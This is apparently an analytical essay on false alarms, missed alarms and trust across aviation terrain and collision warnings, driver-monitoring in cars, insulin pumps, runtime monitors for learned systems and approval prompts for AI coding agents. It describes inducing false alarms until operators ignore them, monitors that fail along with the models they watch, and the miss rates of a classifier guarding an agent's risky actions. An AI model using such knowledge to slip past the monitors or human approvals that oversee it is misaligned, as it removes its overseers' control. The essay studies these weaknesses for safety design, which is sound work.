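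### Silencing the terrain warning

The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to inhibit the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if their airline has approved a procedure for it. No mountain reaches 30,000 feet, so for an aircraft that is actually cruising at 35,000 feet, the base rate of the hazard is zero and every terrain warning is false. Inhibiting the function therefore removes no valid warnings until the aircraft descends.

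During the descent the base rate rises again, and the crew has to remember that the function is off. If they switch it back on, it may still hold false data from an hour earlier. Either way the alarm is less useful than normal, so the crew needs another way to stay clear of the ground, such as charts, ground-based radio aids and the radio altimeter.

One airline pilot, speaking anonymously, told Hunt that crews sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch to silence the warning. Ron Hay, IFALPA's president, said that colleagues get these warnings regularly, and he fears that pilots will become desensitised and lose trust in critical safety systems. The 2024 workgroup described an "increasing normalization of risk". These people know the work well, but they have not measured a cry-wolf effect. Nobody has yet compared how quickly crews with and without experience of spoofing respond to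 a true terrain warning.

These accounts also do not include a crew that dismissed a true terrain warning because of earlier false ones. The nearest case is the Azerbaijan Airlines flight that crashed in Kazakhstan on December 25, 2024, killing 38 people. According to Mondo, the pilots lost GPS and received "pull up" warnings while trying to land in fog. Interference kept them from landing at their destination but was not the main cause of the crash, and Mondo does not report whether the warnings were true or how the crew treated them. The crash of a medical flight in New Mexico in May 2026 involved jamming. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls the NTSB's preliminary report the first in which the board has cited GPS jamming as a factor, but does not mention a false alarm.

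### False alarms as a form of attack

Collision alarms are vulnerable too. On March 1, 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National received TCAS alerts although no other aircraft was near them. Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses. IFALPA warns that spoofing could also corrupt the data that collision-avoidance systems use to track other aircraft. A false resolution advisory is more disruptive than a false terrain warning at cruising altitude, because pilots must follow it promptly and may be close to the ground or to other traffic.

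Neither the anti-drone tests nor most military spoofing is aimed at airliners. But someone who wanted to defeat an alarm could produce the same effect on purpose, without ever touching the alarm itself. In the earlier example of a fallback mode, 5% of checks were hazardous, the detector caught 95% of hazards, and the operator did best to respond when more than 20% of alarms were true. Suppose an attacker raises the false alarm rate from 5% to f and changes nothing else. The PPV becomes

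0.95 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.95 × f) = 0.05 / (0.05 + f)

This falls below 20% once f exceeds 20%. An operator who follows the simple rule will then ignore every alarm, including alarms for the 95% of real hazards that the detector still catches.

Computer security has a well-known version of this problem. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic resembles an attack. An intruder can generate harmless traffic that sets off many such alarms. Analysts may then run out of time to examine them all, or they may conclude that a rule is faulty and turn it off. Either way, they are more likely to miss the real intrusion. Extra staff would help with the workload but would not restore the analysts' trust in the rule.

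An attack also makes past alarms a less reliable guide to an alarm's positive predictive value (PPV). An operator who estimates the PPV from past alarms assumes that the next one will come from the same source, but an attacker can cause false alarms until the operator learns to ignore them, then stop them and strike. However, a sudden run of false alarms is itself evidence that something is wrong. If attackers usually cause such a run just before they strike, the base rate of the real hazard is higher during the run, and an operator who ignores the alarm because of its recent record is underestimating that rate.

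## Alarms that hand control back: cars and insulin pumps

Airline crews have training and checklists for fallback modes, but drivers and people who wear insulin pumps usually get only a manual and a little practice. Many alarms in cars and pumps also signal that the automation has reached a limit and the person has to take over. A false alarm then hands back control unnecessarily, while a missed alarm leaves people unaware that they need to act.

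### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road all the time and step in without waiting for an alarm. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may do something else until the car gives a takeover request, an alarm for the driver to resume control. If the driver does not respond, the car falls back to a minimal-risk condition, usually a controlled stop.

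A Level 3 driver is entitled to assume that they don't need to take over unless an alarm sounds, but this isn't true at Level 2, where the car may fail to detect a hazard it cannot handle.

Level 2 cars also have alarms, many of them about the driver's attention. Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track where the driver is looking. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), the system alerts drivers after they look away from the road for five seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts grow more urgent, and the car finally brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. Stopping in a traffic lane is also dangerous. All three people who died in the two crashes the NTSB investigated were drivers whose cars had stopped in a traffic lane.

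### When only part of the automation drops out

A car can also hand back one part of the driving and keep the rest. BlueCruise combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. Only the steering needs visible lane markings, so the car can stop steering and still hold its speed. A driver who feels the car keeping its distance from the one in front may not realise that it has stopped steering.

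The NTSB describes several other partial losses in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E:

| What happens | What the car still does | What the driver must do | What could alert the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode | Steers and controls speed | Hold the wheel | A different icon, and alerts if the hands stay off |
| The speed exceeds 65 mph | Steers and follows moving vehicles | Brake for stationary vehicles | Nothing specific in the owner's manual |
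| The driver switches off automatic emergency braking | Steers and controls speed | Do all emergency braking | The driver's own memory |

The 65 mph limit is an inhibition, like the one that suppresses collision commands near the ground in an airliner. Above that speed, the cruise control does not slow down for an object that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because at long range a sign or bridge can register as a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Forward collision warning and emergency braking remain available above 65 mph, but they activate only when the system detects a hazard with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and at high speed. Watching the car slow down behind hundreds of moving vehicles would not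 reveal this gap to a driver.

Ford had seen drivers misunderstand such systems before it released BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes internal documents from 2018 and 2019. In the first study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system. Eighty percent did not notice the flashing green light that signaled them to take the wheel, although they noticed the later warnings. A quarter wrongly believed that if the steering failed and the car left its lane, the system would bring it back. In a test of a system Ford was developing, 60% believed this, and 10% did not respond to the first prompts to take over.

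Both companies say the results are out of date. Ford says it improved the graphics and messages before the launch, and that nearly all participants in later tests understood the critical features after one drive. General Motors says the 2018 study does not reflect its current system. The early results still show why one faint signal is a poor way to announce a handover to people who have never seen it.

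In May 2025, a Ford F-150 rolled over on an exit ramp in Ohio. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer, told the company that he had tried to switch BlueCruise off because the truck was drifting, but it would not turn off. Ford says its data show that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor. If Ford is right, the driver thought BlueCruise was still active after it had handed back full control.

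### Drivers who answered the alarms and still crashed

The NTSB's evidence suggests that the two BlueCruise crashes did not result from missed mode changes. On February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio at about 75 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed an alert. Both times, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel within two seconds.

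He received two more alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, because he had been looking away from the road. At that speed, a car covers about 270 metres in eight seconds. He evidently looked up after each alert, but only briefly. In the last five seconds he looked at the central touchscreen three times, for a total of four seconds, and at the road three times, for a total of one second. The monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout.

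It did so because a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset its five-second timer. The driver could reset it without looking long enough to see what was ahead. If a log recorded only whether he responded, he would appear to have complied every time. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of roughly the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for safety in Europe, expects monitoring systems to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and to reset only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds. A system built to that standard would probably have given him another warning.

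The second crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia, where a Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver had received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, the camera recorded her as looking at the windshield, but an image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a phone in the same place and had someone look at it, the software classified that person as watching the road. The NTSB's probable cause also includes alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction and overreliance on the automation, so the crash can't be attributed to alarm design alone.

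The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, suspects a problem in Teslas that is closer to an unannounced fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, depends on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can blind. Separate software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect that its vision was impaired or alerted the driver only just before impact. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene.

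For those drivers, the system was degraded but the displayed mode had not changed, much as on the bridge of the Royal Majesty. Tesla's own analysis found that updated detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The investigation is still open, and because it began with crashes, it cannot show how often the warning works. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

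### False requests and missing ones

Several simulator experiments have compared how false and missing takeover requests affect trust. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris while a simulated Level 3 car drove. Each student went through eight takeover situations, such as a deer or a construction zone ahead. For one group, all eight requests were correct. For another, the second, third, fifth and sixth were false. For a third group, the car gave no request in those four situations. The students rated their trust in the car from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds.

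The students' average trust in the car was 7.97 when every request was correct and 7.70 when half were false, a difference small enough to be chance. It was 5.60 when requests were missing.

False alarms did more harm than misses in Dixon's experiment with the hard-to-read gauge, which seems to contradict this result. But Dixon measured how people performed, whereas Ayoub and colleagues compared how much people said they trusted the vehicle, not its alarms. A needless request interrupts a game but doesn't suggest that the car drives badly, while a missing one leaves the driver facing a hazard without warning. The researchers had also told each group which kind of error to expect. The trust ratings therefore cannot show whether students who received false requests would have been slower to take the wheel the next time.

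A smaller experiment, *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019), had similar results. In it, 19 students sat through 16 short drives with four hazards in each. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.51 when an alarm sounded for every hazard and 3.18 when none did. With one extra false alarm late in the drive, it averaged 3.44. In the ten seconds after a late false alarm, trust fell in 21 of 75 drives but rose in 17. Some students may have taken the alarm as a sign that the system was working.

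The most recent of these experiments made the automation itself fail. In Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, the simulated Level 3 car began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. In half the drives, a message telling the driver to brake appeared when the car was less than five seconds from a collision. In the other half, the driver had to notice the tailgating unaided. The researchers analysed 50 drivers, each of whom experienced the failure with and without the warning, in light and heavy traffic. After each drive, participants rated the system on a seven-point scale:

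| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

The warning affected drivers' ratings more than the traffic did. Drivers rated a car that warned them when it failed higher than one that failed silently, even though the tailgating was the same. But the rating combined questions about whether drivers understood the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy, so a warning could raise the score just by making the car's behaviour easier to understand.

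Overall confidence still dropped sharply. Before the experiment, 74% of the drivers agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car, and afterwards 28% did. Every drive included a failure, so the warnings cannot have prevented most of this loss. No group experienced only faultless drives, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the failures and how much from spending an hour and a half in a simulator.

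### Unnecessary alarms that make sense

People can learn to respond differently to two alarms that are wrong equally often. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007), 64 drivers each spent about 27 minutes in a simulator. They encountered 12 harmless events, such as a parked car straightening its position, and five that required them to brake or steer. Some drivers had no warning system, and some had one that sounded only for the five real hazards.

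The other two groups heard 17 alarms, of which five (29%) signalled a real hazard. In one group, the 12 extra alarms came with the harmless events, so the drivers could see what had set them off. Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms, and they are a kind of nuisance alarm. In the other group, the extra alarms sounded at least 100 metres before or after those events and seemed random.

Drivers braked for 82% of the unnecessary alarms and 35% of the random ones. Part of that gap is expected, because a car edging out of a parking space is a reason to slow down even without an alarm. Responses to the real hazards are a fairer comparison, because every group with a warning system heard the same alarm for the same event. In the four hazards that developed gradually, drivers who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group, including drivers whose system had never been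 wrong. Drivers who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more, much like drivers with no warning.

Trust followed the same pattern, averaging 3.8 on a five-point scale with unnecessary alarms, 3.3 with the accurate system and 2.5 with random alarms. Unnecessary and random alarms had the same positive predictive value (PPV), so PPV alone cannot predict how people will respond. An alarm with a visible cause shows the driver what the system can detect, even when the driver doesn't need to act.

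The groups did not differ measurably, however, when a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive. Drivers who were also searching a list on a touchscreen released the accelerator sooner with random alarms than with no warning, so even a poor alarm helped distracted drivers. The simulator gave as many as 17 alarms in half an hour. In a road test that Lees and Lee cite, a similar system gave about one warning per 100 miles, so a driver would have to cover about 1,700 miles to hear that many. The experiment could not show whether drivers might tire of unnecessary alarms over months.

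This suggests that drivers should be able to see why the car issued a takeover request. At a construction zone the reason is obvious, even if the car could have coped. On an empty road, a request triggered by a drop in the software's confidence for some internal reason will seem random unless the display explains it.

### How an insulin pump leaves automatic mode

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin and have to supply it themselves. A pump delivers a small continuous dose under the skin, and a separate sensor estimates the glucose level every few minutes. The MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, was the first commercial pump to adjust the continuous dose automatically from those readings. Users still had to enter their meals and prick a finger at least twice a day to calibrate the sensor.

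The 670G had two stages of fallback. If sensor readings stopped, a calibration was overdue, or the automatic dose stayed at its upper or lower limit for hours, the pump switched to a fixed "safe basal" rate based on the user's recent needs. It also prompted the user for a finger-prick reading or a new calibration. If the user did not resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the pump left automatic mode and delivered a rate that the user and their clinic had programmed. Glucose that stayed very high for an hour or more could also trigger an alarm and end automatic mode, so users had to take over when their glucose was hardest to control.

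A low-glucose alarm also requires more of the user after the pump leaves automatic mode. In automatic mode, the pump is already cutting the dose when the alarm sounds. In manual mode, it keeps delivering insulin at the programmed rate unless the user has switched on a separate feature that suspends delivery. Unlike a stall, though, the hazard usually develops over minutes or hours, and the user can check their glucose independently with a finger-prick test.

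### Giving up the automation

Many users spent much of their time outside automatic mode. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults who had started using the 670G. They used automatic mode about 66% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth. In a companion paper on why users gave up, Messer and colleagues report that 28 of the 92 (30%) had effectively stopped using automatic mode within six months. Those who stopped rated the calibrations, the number of alarms and the time needed to keep the system working as its worst features.

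These complaints are hard to separate, because an overdue calibration causes an alarm, and ignoring it ends automatic mode. Young people whose glucose control was poorer at the start were also more likely to stop. High glucose could trigger an exit, so those who could benefit most from automation may have had the most alarms.

In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019) found a similar rate at another clinic, where a third of the 79 adults and children who began using automatic mode stopped within a year. Of those who stopped, 62% gave sensor problems as the main reason. This category would cover both inaccurate readings and calibration alarms, so it does not show how many people stopped because of alarms alone.

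Newer pumps stay in automatic mode for longer. In the FLAIR trial (Bergenstal et al., 2021), 113 people aged 14 to 29 used the 670G's algorithm for three months and a more advanced one for another three, in random order. They were in automatic mode 75% of the time with the older algorithm and 86% with the newer one. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) studied more than 9,000 users of Control-IQ, a rival system whose sensor needs no routine finger-prick calibration. If the sensor signal drops out, the pump falls back to its programmed rate, then resumes automatic control by itself when the signal returns. The typical user was in automatic mode 94% of the time, with no decline over a year. The study included only people who kept uploading data all year, so this figure leaves out those who had given up, but the contrast with the 670G is still large.

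Drivers may react to handovers in the same way. After the tailgating experiment, the share of drivers who strongly agreed that they would let an automated car drive when they were tired fell from 22% to 6%. These answers are stated intentions after one simulator session, so they are much weaker evidence than the pump studies, which recorded what people did over months.

Lee and See call this disuse, and counts of unanswered alarms do not measure it. Suppose 70 of 100 pump users answer 90% of their handover alarms and the other 30 answer 40%, for an average response rate of 75%. If those 30 switch automatic mode off for good, the rate among the remaining users rises to 90%, even though the alarms are no better.

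## Monitors and fallbacks for learned AI systems

An automated car that reaches its limits can hand control to the driver. In learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules, engineers often put a simpler program between the learned one and the person, to take over when the learned one runs into problems. A separate component, the runtime monitor, triggers the switch. It works like an alarm, even if it alerts no one, and is prone to the same errors, false alarms and misses.

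### A simple controller behind a learned one

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture and first used it to test complex new controllers safely on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to deep learning. The learned controller performs better, but its safety isn't guaranteed, so a simple, safe controller takes over in situations that could become dangerous. The monitor switches between them using a rule that engineers have to design for each system.

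In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor checks the system's state and the actions that the high-performance controller proposes. It switches to the fallback if those actions may be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. Because the monitor controls both switches, its errors have different consequences in each mode. In normal operation, a false alarm interrupts useful work and a miss lets a failure continue. In fallback mode, a false alarm keeps the system there unnecessarily, and a miss returns control to a model that is still failing.

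Designers also have to decide what to tell the operator. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), lists two possible responses to unfamiliar input: alerting a person to intervene, or switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance. The alert is like a takeover request, so it has to come early enough and the operator has to believe it. A fallback may not require immediate action from the operator, but if the simple controller takes over smoothly, the operator may not notice the change of mode.

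### What the monitor measures

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three types of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- An operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the range for a normal approach.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and amount of edges, and flagged values that were extreme compared with the training images.
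- A model-behaviour monitor compared values inside the model, just before its output, with those from training images it had got right.

Other monitors estimate the model's uncertainty, for instance by running a robot's control model several times for the same action and measuring how much the outputs vary. Some check whether successive outputs are consistent with each other. For example, the monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) detected that a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from a vision model's output without leaving the monitored area.

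A monitor can also check whether a system is about to breach a safety limit. One method uses a barrier certificate, a mathematical function that shows the system will stay within a safe region as long as certain conditions hold. A function learned from data may be wrong, so the monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence against it during operation and raises an alarm once it has enough.

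The runway model was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images. The results of Dario and colleagues imply the following figures for each monitor:

| Monitor | Model errors caught | Alarms that were true | Model errors when the monitor was silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 22% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 38% | 18% |
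| All three | 48% | 24% | 18% |

Together the three monitors caught nearly half of the model's errors, but they also unnecessarily rejected 31% of all images. An alarm from either of the first two hardly changed the chance that the model was wrong. The absence of any alarm was not much more informative, because the model was still wrong on 18% of the images that all three accepted.

These monitors were deliberately simple. The first is meant to detect when the aircraft is outside the conditions the model was designed for, more than to predict errors, so it can correctly raise an alarm even when the model finds the runway. Such alarms are closer to nuisance alarms than false ones. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system.

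### Frames and episodes

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 an hour. If nearly all of them are normal, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% flags about 1,800 normal frames an hour, or one every two seconds. Suppose the model also fails once an hour for three seconds, and the monitor flags 90% of those 30 frames. The operator would get 27 true flags and about 1,800 false ones, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 1.5%.

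Designers can reduce the number of false alarms by grouping flagged frames into episodes and giving one alarm for each. How much this helps depends on how the errors are spread over time. If the monitor gave an alarm only after five flagged frames in a row, and each frame's error were independent of the last, a false alarm would occur about once in 94 hours. But consecutive frames look almost the same, so whatever causes one false flag will probably cause another. If the 1,800 false flags an hour came in two-second runs of 20 frames, for example because of glare, there would be 90 runs an hour, and the five-frame rule would not remove any of them. The rule would also delay every true alarm by 0.4 seconds.

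In robotics, an episode usually means one complete attempt at a task, and researchers often report the share of successful attempts in which the monitor gave any alarm. A 5% rate per attempt produces far fewer false alarms than a 5% rate per frame. If each attempt lasts ten seconds and nearly all succeed, there are 360 attempts an hour, and about 18 of them would have a false alarm. With a 5% rate per frame and independent errors, 99.4% of those attempts would have at least one. Keeping the rate per attempt at 5% would require a rate per frame of about 0.05%.

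If the barrier is valid, the barrier monitor keeps the chance of any false alarm during the whole episode below a value the designer chooses. Checking less often may also reduce false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for a driving model that makes ten plans a second. It points out that each plan covers several seconds and overlaps with the next, so a monitor may not need to check them all.

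### How well current detectors work

The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* caught 29 of 31 failures that the vision system had not flagged, and it gave no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. The result is good, but 100 scenarios are too few to show how likely an alarm is to be correct when failures are rare. The actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the paper's 95% confidence interval. At that rate, if one scenario in 1,000 contained a failure, only about 2.5% of alarms would be correct, compared with all of them if the monitor never gave false alarms.

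A detector may also give more false alarms in use than its designers intended. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors on two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They set each monitor's threshold to give a false alarm on 5% of successful attempts. On new data, a monitor that looked for lack of progress gave false alarms on about 7% of successful attempts. A monitor that read the control model's internal values averaged 26.5% on tasks it had not seen before.

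Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. In the main test, an alarm stopped the attempt and reset the robot. Treating a reset as one unit of cost, an alarm on a failing attempt saved about 0.09 units, because the attempt would soon have run out of time anyway. A false alarm cost about 1.24, for the reset and another attempt. For one of the control models, 13.7% of attempts failed and the lack-of-progress monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. The false alarm rate at which the monitor stops being worth using is therefore

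(0.137 / 0.863) × (0.879 × 0.09) / 1.24 ≈ 1%

At 7%, obeying the monitor was worse than ignoring it. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth obeying only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

Having the same alarms trigger a short recovery movement instead of a reset cut the extra harm they did by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor clearly did better than leaving the robot alone. When the researchers weakened one control model so that it failed more often, the monitor that read the model's internal values did better than no intervention in three of six tests. The higher failure rate made this monitor's alarms more useful, as it can in a fallback mode.

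The researchers assumed these costs, and real robots can break things. All 262 failures in the study were attempts that ran out of time, so counting elapsed steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. A monitor can therefore get a high accuracy score on such data just by flagging attempts that have gone on for a long time, so researchers need to measure when the alarm comes. *ReAP* (2026) includes timing in its main score and treats a missed failure as the latest possible alarm.

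Changing conditions make an alarm threshold less reliable. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that keeps learning after deployment. Its false alarm rate was 8% to 9% in most simulated tests, close to its target, but 19% to 37% when several conditions changed at once. The researchers also tried the monitor on a real robot but reported no false alarm rate there because they had only five runs for setting the threshold.

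### When the monitor fails with the model

Dario and colleagues also added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the runway images. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the model-behaviour monitor caught only 6% of those errors.

Its alarms had also come to indicate that the model was more likely to be right. The model was wrong on about 36% of the images that the monitor flagged and 89% of those it accepted. On the original images, the monitor's PPV was almost the same, with 38% of alarms true, but the model was wrong on only 20% of images overall, so errors were nearly twice as common among flagged images as among all images. An operator who knew only the PPV would have missed this reversal.

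The monitor failed because it depended on the model it monitored. It checks the model's internal values for each detected runway, so if noise hides the runway completely, it may have nothing to check. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty had a similar weakness, since it compared two estimates that came from the same compass and speed log.

The unfamiliar-input monitor uses only the image, not the model. Under heavy noise it caught every error, but only by rejecting every image. Under light noise it rejected nearly all images, although the model was still right on 68%. An alarm that sounds constantly can justify switching to a fallback, but it can't show which of the model's outputs are wrong.

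A monitor's error rates in normal mode may not apply after the switch to the fallback. The simple controller moves the system differently, so the monitor will receive data unlike the data its designers used to set its threshold. If the monitor reads the learned model's internal values, those values no longer describe the controller in charge, and they may not exist if the model is off. The condition that triggered the switch, such as fog or a damaged camera, may also affect the monitor. Engineers therefore need to measure the monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate again with the fallback in control. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested their monitors while the learned model was in control, so their figures cannot show whether switching back would be safe.

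### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has studied for years how pilots come to trust a system that takes control from them. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) in September 2014, after decades of development. The system compares the F-16's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. Auto-GCAS is not a learned system, and it reverses the roles in a Simplex design because the automation is the fallback for a pilot who may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

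Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) states that nuisance warnings led pilots to turn them off. An official study in 2005–06 found that the rate of crashes into terrain had not changed despite the many ground warning systems added.

The developers of Auto-GCAS therefore limited how early it could act. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Previous developers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests suggested defining it by time. Pilots accepted a recovery if it was forceful and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground. All the errors in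 the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery had to fit within that 1.5 seconds. The developers ranked avoiding a collision below doing no harm and not interfering with the mission.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, which move towards each other as a recovery approaches, and a manoeuvre that matched their training. Pilots could switch the system off or cancel a recovery, but according to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, the system limits smaller corrections because tests showed that overriding it for 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet.

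Test pilots may judge a new system differently from pilots who fly with it every day. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews with operational F-16 pilots. These pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. They trusted it more because it had saved lives, and they tended to blame its faults on hardware. But the researchers also found that the marks on the display could change how pilots flew. Lyons and colleagues had already raised the concern that pilots might use the marks to fly closer to the ground. Interviews show what pilots consider important, but not how much each additional nuisance activation would reduce their trust.

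Designers of learned systems could copy the method by asking operators when an intervention feels unnecessary and setting the limit from their answers. The 1.5 seconds would be much harder to copy, because engineers can calculate the last moment at which an F-16 will clear a hill, but a learned robot may have no clear equivalent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for such a moment by restarting failed attempts from many saved points. With one of the control models, only 14 of 66 failures had any point from which the robot was likely to succeed by carrying on. Allowing the recovery movement raised this to 34. Where the robot could have succeeded by carrying on, every monitor raised its alarm too late more than half the time.

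Auto-GCAS also has the advantage of being independent of the pilot it backs up. A pilot's blackout does not affect the system's map or sensors, whereas noise in a camera image can disable both a vision model and its monitor.

### AI agents that ask for approval

Operators may want to take back control when automation proves unreliable. In an experiment motivated by failures of AI-enabled autonomy, 45 people did several simulated control tasks at once, at five levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. The automation was 50%, 70% or 99% reliable, and a visual signal appeared when it failed. When the automation failed repeatedly, participants tended to say they would have chosen a lower level. They could not change the level, so the experiment did not measure how quickly they would act on that preference.

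Users of AI coding agents do have that choice. Anthropic's Claude Code can prompt the user for approval before it runs a command, or run commands without asking. Most of the commands that trigger a prompt are harmless, so an approval prompt is like an alarm with a very low threshold. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

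Users give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Anthropic's study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also found that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The study describes the change as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that some users may just be changing a default setting they never wanted.

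### What a 97% approval rate can hide

A high approval rate does not show that users are wrongly dismissing warnings, because it does not count the dangerous commands they approve. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are for dangerous commands. The careful one reads them all, and the careless one approves 97% at random:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands approved | 0 of 10 | About 10 of 10 |
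| Safe commands approved | 970 of 990 | About 960 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because it is unsuitable rather than dangerous, so the two rates are hard to compare.

To find out what people miss, researchers have to include commands they know are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

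This is much stronger evidence that people miss dangerous prompts. The command was on the screen, so checking it took only a few seconds. In Manzey's experiments, most people checked even when nine alarms in ten were false, but they expected some true alarms, while the testers may have seen dozens of harmless prompts and no dangerous ones. The testers were also in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own code. The result doesn't show whether they read the command and judged it safe or approved it without reading it, and only the first would be wrongful dismissal. Anthropic also had a stake in the comparison, since it was about to make its automatic mode the default.

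In that mode, a classifier checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. To limit false alarms, Anthropic's engineers built it in two stages. A fast filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions reduces this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%, based on only 52 real cases. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the fast filter's alarms would be correct, compared with 17% of the alarms from the two stages together.

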